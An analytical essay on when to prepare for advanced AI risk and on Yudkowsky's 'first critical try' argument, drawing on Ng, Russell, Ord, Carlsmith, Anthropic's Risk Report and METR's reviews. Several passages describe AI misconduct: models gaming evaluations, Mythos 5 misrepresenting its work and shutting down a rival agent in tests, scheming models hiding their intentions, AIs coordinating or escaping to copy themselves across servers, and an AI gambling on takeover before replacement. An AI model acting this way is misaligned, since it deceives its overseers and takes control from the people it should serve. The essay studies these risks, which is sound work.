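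Ng did not rule out dangerous AI, but he thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He also thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", so nobody could know what to protect against. His evidence was that the machine translation systems of 2015 had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet translated worse than people who had read a small fraction of those texts. His nearer worry was that AI would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he had no objection to committees on the distant risk but did not want to sit on one.

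Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied that the right time to start depends on both how far away the problem is and how long preparation takes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, retells Russell's example in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship and knew it would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Russell also answered the Mars comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The world was already putting enormous resources into more capable AI, so he thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

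Under Russell's principle, the time left before work must start is the time until the danger arrives minus the time needed to prepare. If a safeguard takes 15 years to develop and the danger is 30 years away, the work has to start within 15 years. If the danger is 300 years away, the work can wait for centuries, so the principle refutes Ng only if the distance is shorter than he thought. Yudkowsky adds a useful test, which is to ask anyone who prefers to wait what work should start and how long before the danger arrives. Someone who can't answer has probably not thought about preparation time.

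Human-level AI has turned out to be much closer than Ng thought. In a later letter, *AGI Progress Report*, written once language models had become popular, he called the latest advances one year of progress in "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". Many forecasters would now call even that far too long. His observation about translation was correct, and language models are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads. But this did not determine how soon human-level AI would arrive, because companies could supply the extra text and computing power.

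Ng's claim that nobody could work on the problem productively has also held up poorly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper cited in Yudkowsky's essay, described the problem of an AI that earns a high score in ways its designers did not intend. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 very similarly, as the work of models that put scoring well on evaluations ahead of their designers' wishes. So researchers could identify a real failure ten years early, from systems far weaker than today's. But their warning did not prevent it, and a supporter of Ng could fairly say that OpenAI learned more from the accident than from the warning.

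### A break-even rule

Suppose that some early action costs C. If AI arrives early, before other preparations are ready, the action lowers the chance of a loss D by r. If AI arrives late, assume for now that the action turns out to be useless. With p as the chance of early arrival, the expected benefit is p × r × D, and the action pays when

p × r × D > C, or p > C ÷ (r × D)

Suppose the action costs 1 unit, perhaps a billion dollars, and lowers the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so r is 0.02. If the loss would be 100 units, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.02 × 100), or 50%, and the action is worth taking only if early arrival is more likely than not. If the loss would be 1,000 units, the threshold is 5%, so even someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive late should pay for the action.

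The rule is easiest to misuse by putting in a loss so large that even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify almost anything. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, replies to an AI researcher who dismissed worries about superintelligence as a form of Pascal's Wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward should outweigh everything else. The post argues that the comparison fails once the probability is more than tiny. Few forecasters now think the chance of AGI arriving early is that small, and r is the harder number to defend. Ng said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which amounts to saying that r was close to zero, and in that case no loss is large enough to make the action worthwhile.

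The simple rule also leaves out a good reason to wait, which is that people will know more later. Suppose a government can spend its money now or later but not both. If it waits and AI arrives early, it has missed its chance. If it waits and AI arrives late, it buys better-informed work, with a net gain of W after paying for it. Spending now means giving up W whenever AI arrives late, so the condition becomes

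p × r × D > C + (1 − p) × W, or p > (C + W) ÷ (r × D + W)

When W is zero, this reduces to the simple rule. If late work is twice as effective, lowering the chance of the loss by four percentage points, W is 0.04 × 100 − 1 = 3 for the smaller loss and 39 for the larger one. The table, which again uses invented numbers, gives the chance of early arrival above which acting now is better.

| Assumption | Loss of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
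|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 50% | 5% |
| Money can go to early or late work but not both, and late work is twice as effective | 80% | 68% |
| The same, but early work helps just as much if AI arrives late | 67% | 51% |

When waiting is a real alternative, higher stakes do much less to justify acting now, because a larger loss also makes later work more valuable. But the threshold's jump from 5% to 68% depends on the assumption that the government can fund only early or only late research. A rich country can usually afford both, and then the threshold falls back to 5%. The assumption fits scarce resources, such as a legislature's attention or the few experts in a new field.

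The calculation also assumes that a government that waits can do nothing if AI arrives early. If the government had enough warning to make a rushed effort, acting now would add less and the threshold would be higher still. So the case for waiting depends partly on whether anyone would notice in time.

### Whether there will be an alarm

In his essay, Yudkowsky argues that no clear signal will come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people trying to look calm while they watch each other for a cue. A fire alarm is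 weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was approaching, but none that would make people agree it was time to act. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. He expected experts to be able to explain away any later milestone in the same way.

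History gives little reason for confidence that insiders can predict when a technology will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Outsiders do worse because the timing depends on what the leading team knows, and most experts know less.

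A panel of famous AI researchers had just agreed that AGI was very far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers.

A reader's comment under the essay uses a 20-sided die to explain why AGI might feel no closer just before it arrives. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should expect 20 more rolls at the start, and still expect 20 more just before the final roll. If the missing insights for AGI arrive at random like this, an honest forecaster will estimate the same number of years until AGI right up to its arrival. But people can watch progress build up when it comes from steadily adding computing power. METR's time horizons have grown more like that, which is one reason to think the essay is too pessimistic about forecasting.

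Yudkowsky's main prediction, that the signs of approaching general AI would remain open to dispute, has held up well. Mother Jones collected reactions to the state of AI in November 2026. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Most people who fear such outcomes still thought they were a few years away, and many others reject the premises. OpenAI had just published richer data than METR's public report on Anthropic contained. METR had found that the rate of progress of Anthropic's models had doubled, while OpenAI found only a small increase for its own models on a similar measure.

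Access to the evidence Anthropic redacted did not settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

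Yudkowsky was less accurate about the reason for the disagreement. He thought fear of looking foolish would keep people from saying that AGI was close. In 2026 OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive publicly said that it had arrived, and a few critics asked them for definitions. The disagreement has outlasted most of the embarrassment, so a better explanation is that the evidence is ambiguous and people mean different things by AGI.

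Another comment under the essay points out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to do so. This suggests that people could build an alarm for AI by choosing a sign in advance and agreeing what to do when it appears. Anthropic has tried something similar. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the company's threshold as the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

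In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR investigated and, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), called it "plausible" that they had already done so by 15 July. So even though Anthropic had defined the threshold itself and had all its own data, there was room to dispute whether its models had reached it. The threshold was still better than none, because METR had a definite claim to check.

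Etzioni proposed a looser kind of alarm, in which certain achievements would act as "canaries", like the birds miners once took underground to warn them of gas. The forum post replying to him objects that there may be too little time between these achievements and the arrival of AGI. Russell's subtraction applies here too, since a warning two years ahead is too late for a safeguard that takes five years.

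### Which work to do early

Some kinds of work lose much more than others by starting too soon. The philosopher Toby Ord compared them in 2014 in an analysis for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant risk may discover that it was the wrong risk or the wrong approach, that other people would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. But he also gives four reasons to start early:

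- **Course setting.** A change of direction is worth more the sooner it happens.
- **Self-improvement.** A new skill or a better-run organisation keeps paying off for years.
- **Growth.** An hour spent persuading other people to work on a problem could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth.** Some projects have stages that must follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper, and adding people cannot compress them much.

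Ord guessed that research on specific risks in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later, while work to grow the field or set its direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended about a decade of mostly general preparation, followed by more research on specific risks. Readers replied that a field needs real research to attract people, and that researchers learn things by trying that they would never work out by thinking alone. Ord had already allowed for some early research for these reasons.

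Ord's advice relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a subgroup of leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and many forecasters now think there is far less time. Ord's decade of general preparation also ended in 2024. When the risk is close, nearsightedness is a weaker reason for delay, and growth has less time to compound. A field that grows by 25% a year becomes about nine times as large in ten years, but only 1.6 times as large in two. If the shorter forecasts are right, Ord's reasoning implies that most of the effort should now go into direct work, starting with projects that have many stages.

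Improving tools can be a reason to act now or to wait. In 2017, Yudkowsky reported a common estimate that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier. He meant this as a warning that AGI could come sooner than its present difficulty suggests, but it is also a good argument for leaving difficult research until the tools improve, especially now that AI does some of the research. The argument does not apply to work that better tools hardly speed up, such as negotiating a treaty or collecting years of evidence on how well a safeguard holds up.

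Lawmakers face a related problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they do, whole industries depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the car thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

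Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to tell the two halves of this dilemma apart. The company once promised to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough, but has since dropped that promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The company may have made the promise before it knew enough. Slowing down may also have become too expensive for a company with, on one critic's list, $500 billion in deals for computing power.

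Power over a technology does not always shrink with time, though. Amodei recalls that letting the government block the release of AI models was at or beyond the edge of acceptable opinion when he argued for it in June 2026. He thinks opinion has since moved. Visible danger can build political support for control, even as industries resist it.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, so that people can act early and correct their mistakes as they learn. This is sensible advice for most technologies, but it works only if people can correct their mistakes, and the argument about irreversible failure is that they won't be able to.

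### Dangers that arrive before AGI

Under the strict definition, AI becomes AGI only when it overcomes its last weakness, but a single very strong ability can be dangerous long before that. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay explains why this is likely. Suppose AGI requires three abilities, and AI reaches human level in one first. Developers will keep improving that ability while they work on the other two, so it will be far above human level by the time the last one gets there. People who wait for AGI may therefore prepare years too late for AI hacking, or for whichever dangerous ability comes first.

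In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. Nobody had deployed it yet, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

Anthropic had already kept the same model from the public because of its hacking ability. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model to security companies first so they could fix the most important programs. Amodei says the company had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June,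 when it had stronger safeguards, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

These months show that people can sometimes prepare after a danger appears. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that people who will not act without an alarm will, at best, act too late to help much. That was too strong for this case, because the danger was specific, security companies could demonstrate it for themselves, and the remedy took only months. It also helped that Anthropic controlled the model and chose to wait. If a competitor had released a similar model in March, the security companies would have had much less time.

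Even people who dismiss forecasts of doom can accept that such preparation is worthwhile. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of apocalyptic claims about technology doubt that AI will soon act in its own interests, and expect new risks to look much like old ones. But they agree that governments and criminals can use AI to do harm, and that software can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous.

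### Safety that comes from weakness

With misalignment, unlike misuse, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, looking mainly at Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic has not detected is very unlikely to affect everything they do, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

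Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in February. The Japanese technology site ITmedia describes some of the behaviour behind the change. In controlled tests designed to bring out bad behaviour, Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of the quality of its work. It also shut down a rival when several Claude agents competed in one workspace.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in a report for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic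 withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is weaker evidence than METR's 11-week study of the company's research. Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed parts, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

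Whether a low risk stays low depends on why it is low. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it tries to, the safeguards fail and it is capable enough to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances are 5%, 40% and 1%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.02%. If alignment and safeguards stay the same but the model's successor has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk rises fiftyfold to 1%.

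Much of the safety in July therefore came from the gap between current AI and AGI, which has narrowed since. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant abilities will change suddenly as models grow. Developers who rely on their models' weakness for safety need to know when the models are no longer weak, but Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

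## The argument that trial and error will not work

People learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by seeing what happened, limiting the damage and doing better next time. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this approach is "unworkable" for existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, smallpox and two world wars were terrible, but they left survivors, and people's attitudes to risk come from long experience with such disasters. After an existential disaster, nobody could use the lesson. People would have to foresee these risks and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

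Bostrom's first man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, because some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk, since people have to make decisions with the knowledge they have. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) describes what happened later. In 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear bomb would set fire to the nitrogen in the air, and concluded that it would not. In 1954 the United States tested such a bomb, Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers could correct this mistake, but if physicists had been wrong about the nitrogen, nobody would have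 been left to correct the error.

James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, restates the difficulty with an idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Mistakes do harm, so people and animals learn how to learn, forming habits that work for a whole class of problems and let them solve each new one with fewer mistakes. With existential risks, people would need such habits without having made the mistakes that normally produce them. Burton also criticises Bostrom's sharp line between disasters that end everything and disasters that people survive, because he thinks it draws attention to the final event and away from the process leading up to it, when people could intervene. Bostrom partly allows for this in a footnote, noting that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the odds of a large one, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no such precedent.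 People who disagree about AI often disagree about whether it has one.

### The argument applied to AI

Bostrom's list of possible disasters already included a badly programmed superintelligence. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the lack of a second chance the centre of his case. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) contains the best-known statement of it, that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He means the first time they run an AI so capable that, if it were misaligned, it would kill everyone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

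1. At some point, an AI system or a group of them will be able to take control from humanity if it tries.
2. If it succeeds, people will not be able to undo the result or try again.
3. Conditions at that point will differ from the conditions of every earlier test.
4. So people need methods that work before they reach that point, although they cannot have tested them under the conditions that matter.

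Yudkowsky thinks scientists could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the good solutions to be simple, but he thinks people will make the critical try with complicated, fragile ones. His example is the activation function, a small component of neural networks. For decades most researchers used a complicated and fragile one, until they found that a far simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better. He also expects people to be in a hurry, because weaker and weaker groups will become able to build dangerous AI.

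Retries can make success much more likely. Suppose a method has a 30% chance (an invented number) of working on each independent try. The chance that ten tries all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one works is about 97%. With only one try, equally good engineers would have a 30% chance of success.

Real retries usually help more than this, because engineers change the design after a failure. They can also help less. If 30% is the chance that the whole approach is sound, and an unsound approach always fails, then ten tries with the same approach are no more likely to succeed than one. Retries help only when people learn from them or luck varies between them.

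### Three failures

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He complained that many people in AI safety misunderstood phrases such as "only one try", and suggested "irretrievability" instead. He used three main examples, each to answer a different reason for confidence.

Some people are confident because they expect to be able to correct an AI after releasing it, but an error can disable the means of correcting it. This happened to Viking 1, a lander that worked on Mars for six years. Nobody could go there to repair it, so NASA's engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive the message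 that would have fixed the mistake. Similarly, people can correct an AI by shutting it down or retraining it only as long as nothing has disabled those options. A reader objected in the comments on *Irretrievability* that more careful checking before the update could have prevented the Viking error. That is probably true, but people build correction mechanisms because checks miss things.

Testing can miss failures that appear only in real use, though others are confident because AI developers test their systems first. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had earlier probes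 to learn from and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on Earth. But no test on the ground reproduced exactly how vapour would leak and build up over 11 months without gravity.

The third source of confidence is that people will get many chances to learn along the way. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, from 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. Its commanders expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack by at least three days and probably a week. In May 1940 the German army got through quickly, and France fell before it could use what it had learned. France could recover from losing a soldier, a fort or a battle, but not the war. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project is repeatable because many of its parts are. In his example, a shoe company can make many prototypes, but most founders get only one chance at the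 company.

Readers corrected the military history. The forts were meant to push a German attack north into the Low Countries, where the Allied armies could meet it, so the fatal mistake was about the Ardennes rather than the forts. The correction does little harm to the argument and adds to it. Yudkowsky mentions that French war games had suggested an attack through the Ardennes was possible, and that the commanders ignored them, so France could have learned of the weakness without losing a war.

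One reader in the same discussion described all three cases in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. A system drifts and a controller corrects it, each at some speed. Controllers could no longer correct Viking 1, nobody noticed Mars Observer's drift, and France misjudged both speeds. AI could be worse on all counts, because it might act faster than people can respond, interfere with the correction or hide the drift. This version of the argument has the advantage that people can measure parts of it, such as how long they take to notice that an AI is misbehaving and how long they then take to stop it.

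Three hand-picked failures cannot show how often one-try projects fail. The alignment researcher Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, made this objection to an earlier book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He complained that they describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mention the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Viking 1 was itself a success, landing safely on a planet where NASA had never landed anything and then working for six years.

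Yudkowsky answers that good engineers succeed at such projects mainly by refusing the impossible ones. A space probe starts from a design that, according to well-understood science, should work if nothing surprising happens, and the enormous effort goes into avoiding surprises. If someone asked the same engineers for a contagious virus that safely stops people from ageing, they would refuse, because nobody has a theory of what it would look like. He thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model. If he is right, building superintelligence is more like making the virus than the probe, so much of his pessimism comes from how little people understand about AI, and only part of it from having a single try.

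### Learning something and learning enough

Critics have often taken Yudkowsky to mean that people can learn nothing about alignment from weaker AI, but he denies ever having meant this. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill them. In the 2026 essay he makes the same point about Mars Observer, saying that NASA had learned a great deal from earlier probes, without which the mission would have failed much sooner, but "had not learned enough". Others, such as Paul Christiano and Sam Marks, expect people to learn much more from experiments on weaker systems than Yudkowsky expects.

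A reader defended the distinction with the example of a painter who wonders whether she will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money does not answer her question. But the same distinction limits what Yudkowsky's essay can show. If the question is how much people will have learned by the critical moment, historical analogies cannot answer it, and several readers pointed out that the essay offers no estimate for AI. The essay makes a good case against the view that having experiments is sufficient, but a much weaker one against the view that there will be enough of them.

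How much people learn also depends on whether they can see their failures. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes ways that trial and error can fail long before any catastrophe. In one example, a software executive pays programmers for every reduction in error messages on the executive's dashboard. The programmers then make the software fail without reporting errors, so customers are no better off and nobody can see what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human ratings has the same effect, since it removes the faults that raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

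In another of his examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, and its plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real case of slow feedback. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the damage to people's brains.

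One objection is that organisations often hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology. Hidden problems like those in his examples make the earlier tries less valuable, and this does not depend on the last try being fatal. The 97% figure in the ten-try calculation is correct only if someone can tell which of the ten worked. If nobody can, the people choosing a method have only a 30% chance of picking one that works.

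### How many extinction risks are "one try"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined whether there has to be a first critical try at all. He began by arguing that critical tries are ordinary. Anyone who drinks from a bottle of water is making one, because a drinker killed by poison in the water could not learn from the mistake. Someone who wants never to have a certain kind of failure must avoid it every time, not only the first. Every existential risk, by definition, rules out learning from failure. Carlsmith imagines a small scientific experiment near a supervolcano. In theory it might set off an eruption that ends humanity, but this is no reason for alarm if the evidence shows that it is extremely unlikely.

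Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised the same difficulty. One asked in the comments whether every extinction risk is a one-try problem, and gave an approaching asteroid, extreme global warming and engineered humans as test cases. A good reply was that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid usually sets a time limit, and with enough warning people could send a mission to deflect it, observe the result and send another. Relying on a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could test it until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence is also a critical try, because it might stop people from launching a better one.

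The probability of failure matters most, so calling something a single try does not make it dangerous. The lack of a second chance still makes failure much worse, and it removes the easiest way to make failure less likely, which is to fail on a small scale first. People know a bottle of water is safe because billions have drunk from similar bottles, but they have no such record for AI that could take over.

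Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get very complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They do it by working in safer conditions that resemble the dangerous ones until they have learned enough to be confident. He thinks the real worry about AI is that people will not be able to do this, and he separates that claim from the fact that there is only one critical try. Someone can accept that the critical try is coming and still expect people to learn enough in safer conditions first. People can even learn from catching an AI that tries and fails to take over.

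He adds that people may not need skill to avoid a disaster, even when they can't rule it out. Suppose developers fear that a model is scheming, which means pretending to be aligned until it can take power. They might give this a 10% chance because they don't know whether their kind of training ever produces schemers. If it never does, the release is safe however little skill they have. Going ahead with a 10% chance of disaster would still be reckless. But people who say that developers must "solve" scheming or die are assuming that it will appear unless someone prevents it.

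### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could take control from humanity if it tried. Until then, people can rely on the AI being too weak to take over, but afterwards their survival depends on what it chooses to do. He distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which can belong to one AI or to many.

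| Advantage | Who could take over | How avoidable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from other AIs | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs that are able to act together | Harder to avoid, though people could rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, or stop them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | A group of AIs that all seek power within a short period, without a common plan | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough |
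| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share the same goals and the same origin. A thousand copies of a model working towards one aim could therefore have a unilateral advantage. He thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from getting one, by spreading power widely and keeping defensive technology up to date. This would be difficult if one AI improved very quickly or started far ahead.

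The usual way to restrain a powerful AI is to use other AIs, which creates a new problem. Suppose a developer builds Agent A, which is so capable that people can only hold it in check with Agents B, C and D. These might guard computer systems against it or check work that no human can follow. Agent A cannot take over alone, but all four together perhaps could. To avoid this, Carlsmith suggests that some of the restraint could come from software that is not an agent, from tools whose behaviour people can verify, or from defences that are naturally stronger than the attack. People could also prevent the agents from communicating privately. He doubts that such measures would hold against highly superintelligent systems, and thinks it likely that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over by working together if development continues unabated.

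AIs could rebel at around the same time without communicating. Agent A might escape from a company and copy itself across server farms in one country, and Agent B might do the same elsewhere without knowing about A. People may have dealt with A before B begins if the escapes are six months apart, but they may not be able to cope if the escapes are days apart. Many AIs are unlikely to rebel at the same moment by chance, but they could have a common reason. A war or natural disaster could make it easier for all of them to seize power, or the first attempt could persuade others to join before people tighten their controls.

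This analysis complicates the first premise, because there may be no single date on which AI becomes able to take over. An AI's chance of success may rise gradually from one model to the next, and people will not necessarily know when it has become high. Carlsmith also notes that anyone who relies on a model being too weak to take over is making a critical try with that assumption. METR thought in 2026 that the low risk from Anthropic's models rested mainly on such weakness, so people who underestimate a model's ability could make the first critical try without deciding to.

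The analysis also shows that the premise depends partly on what people do, since they might prevent a unilateral advantage for a long time and delay the other kinds. Even if they fully succeeded, the outcome could still be bad. People could gradually hand decisions to AI because anyone who kept making their own would lose to competitors, and end up without real control even though no AI ever had the power to seize it.

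### More than one critical try

One success would probably not end the problem, though the word "first" implies that it would. Even if the first AI with a decisive advantage turns out to be safe, developers will probably build a more capable one. Nielsen writes that a civilisation has to solve the alignment problem "over and over again", and that any beings that replaced humanity would have the same problem with their own successors.

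A safety standard that seems strict for one deployment can be far too low for a series of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers make 50 critical deployments, each with an independent 99% chance of being safe. The chance that all 50 are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each deployment would need about a 99.9% chance of being safe.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risks are independent and constant.

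| Risk of disaster in each of 50 deployments | Chance that all 50 are safe |
|---|---|
| 1% each, independent | 60% |
| 0.1% each, independent | 95% |
| 1% at first, halving each time | 98% |
| 1% each, all from the same unknown fact | 99% |

The last row uses Carlsmith's point about scheming. If the whole 1% is the chance that a certain kind of training produces schemers, nearly all the risk comes from the first deployment, and the next 49 add almost nothing. The third row shows what happens if each generation of AI helps make the next one safer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the general rule. In an endless series of independent critical tries, the chance of failure on the nth try has to fall faster than 1/n, or a failure will eventually happen. So safety does not have to be perfect on each try, but it does have to keep improving fast enough.

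Actual estimates are much worse than 1%. A comment on the same essay, apparently by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of passing a single critical try at about two thirds, even if the only problems are novelty and ordinary optimism. At that rate, two tries in a row would both succeed only 44% of the time. He expects several critical tries during an intelligence explosion, because the first AI able to deceive its developers will probably not be able to work out a method that keeps every later generation aligned. After adding poor understanding, company secrecy and above all competition, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies carry on as planned. These figures are one person's judgment, and he says he has no good quantitative way to estimate them.

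### Which premises need evidence

The second premise is mostly true by definition, since people cannot try again if an AI has killed everyone or holds power so firmly that nobody can remove it. But a misaligned model that cheats on its tests or pursues its aims incompetently would fail without taking over, and developers could fix it. One reader therefore thought the main disagreement was about how often failed alignment would produce a scheming AI rather than a merely faulty one, which is an empirical question.

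The first premise needs evidence about AI abilities, the strength of people's defences and the choices developers make. It also assumes that a misaligned AI would succeed. One reader pointed out that the German army also had only one try in 1940, and won. In a war, each side needs only to make fewer mistakes than the other. An AI that has never taken over the world would face conditions it had never tested. If it failed, people would get a warning, though the same reader doubted that this would lead them to prevent later attempts for good. A participant in the discussion under Barak's review suggested that an AI might gamble on a 10% chance of success if it expected its developers to replace it with a stronger one.

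The third premise is partly true by definition, because no test can be safe and also give an AI a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom someone is considering making dictator of the country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would not be a very good test, because the townspeople could still beat him up if he abused his power. Bob may behave differently when he has more to gain, just as someone who is honest with ten dollars may steal a billion.

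But two situations can differ without the difference mattering. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a machine built in America usually still works in Australia. Whether AI is more like Bob or the machine is a question of fact. The comment attributed to Kokotajlo gives one good reason to expect AI to be harder than most engineering. An AI, unlike a rocket, may try to work out whether it is being tested, and may behave differently if it thinks it is not.

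Barak thinks the example of Bob leaves out the stages in between. He says there would be many Bobs, who would do an intern's work, then run a team, a town and a province. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide bad intentions perfectly while failing at other tasks. If AI brings disaster, he expects people to have "had many shots and missed them all". Unlike in the failure Yudkowsky describes, they would have had the chance to learn. Another participant replied that people could fix every failure they saw and still miss the last one, because only an AI that can take over tests whether the final repair worked.

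Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The one-try argument alone does not settle any of them. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can accept all three premises and conclude that people will probably succeed on the first try. The argument becomes alarming when combined with Yudkowsky's view that people do not understand AI well, which is hard to dispute.

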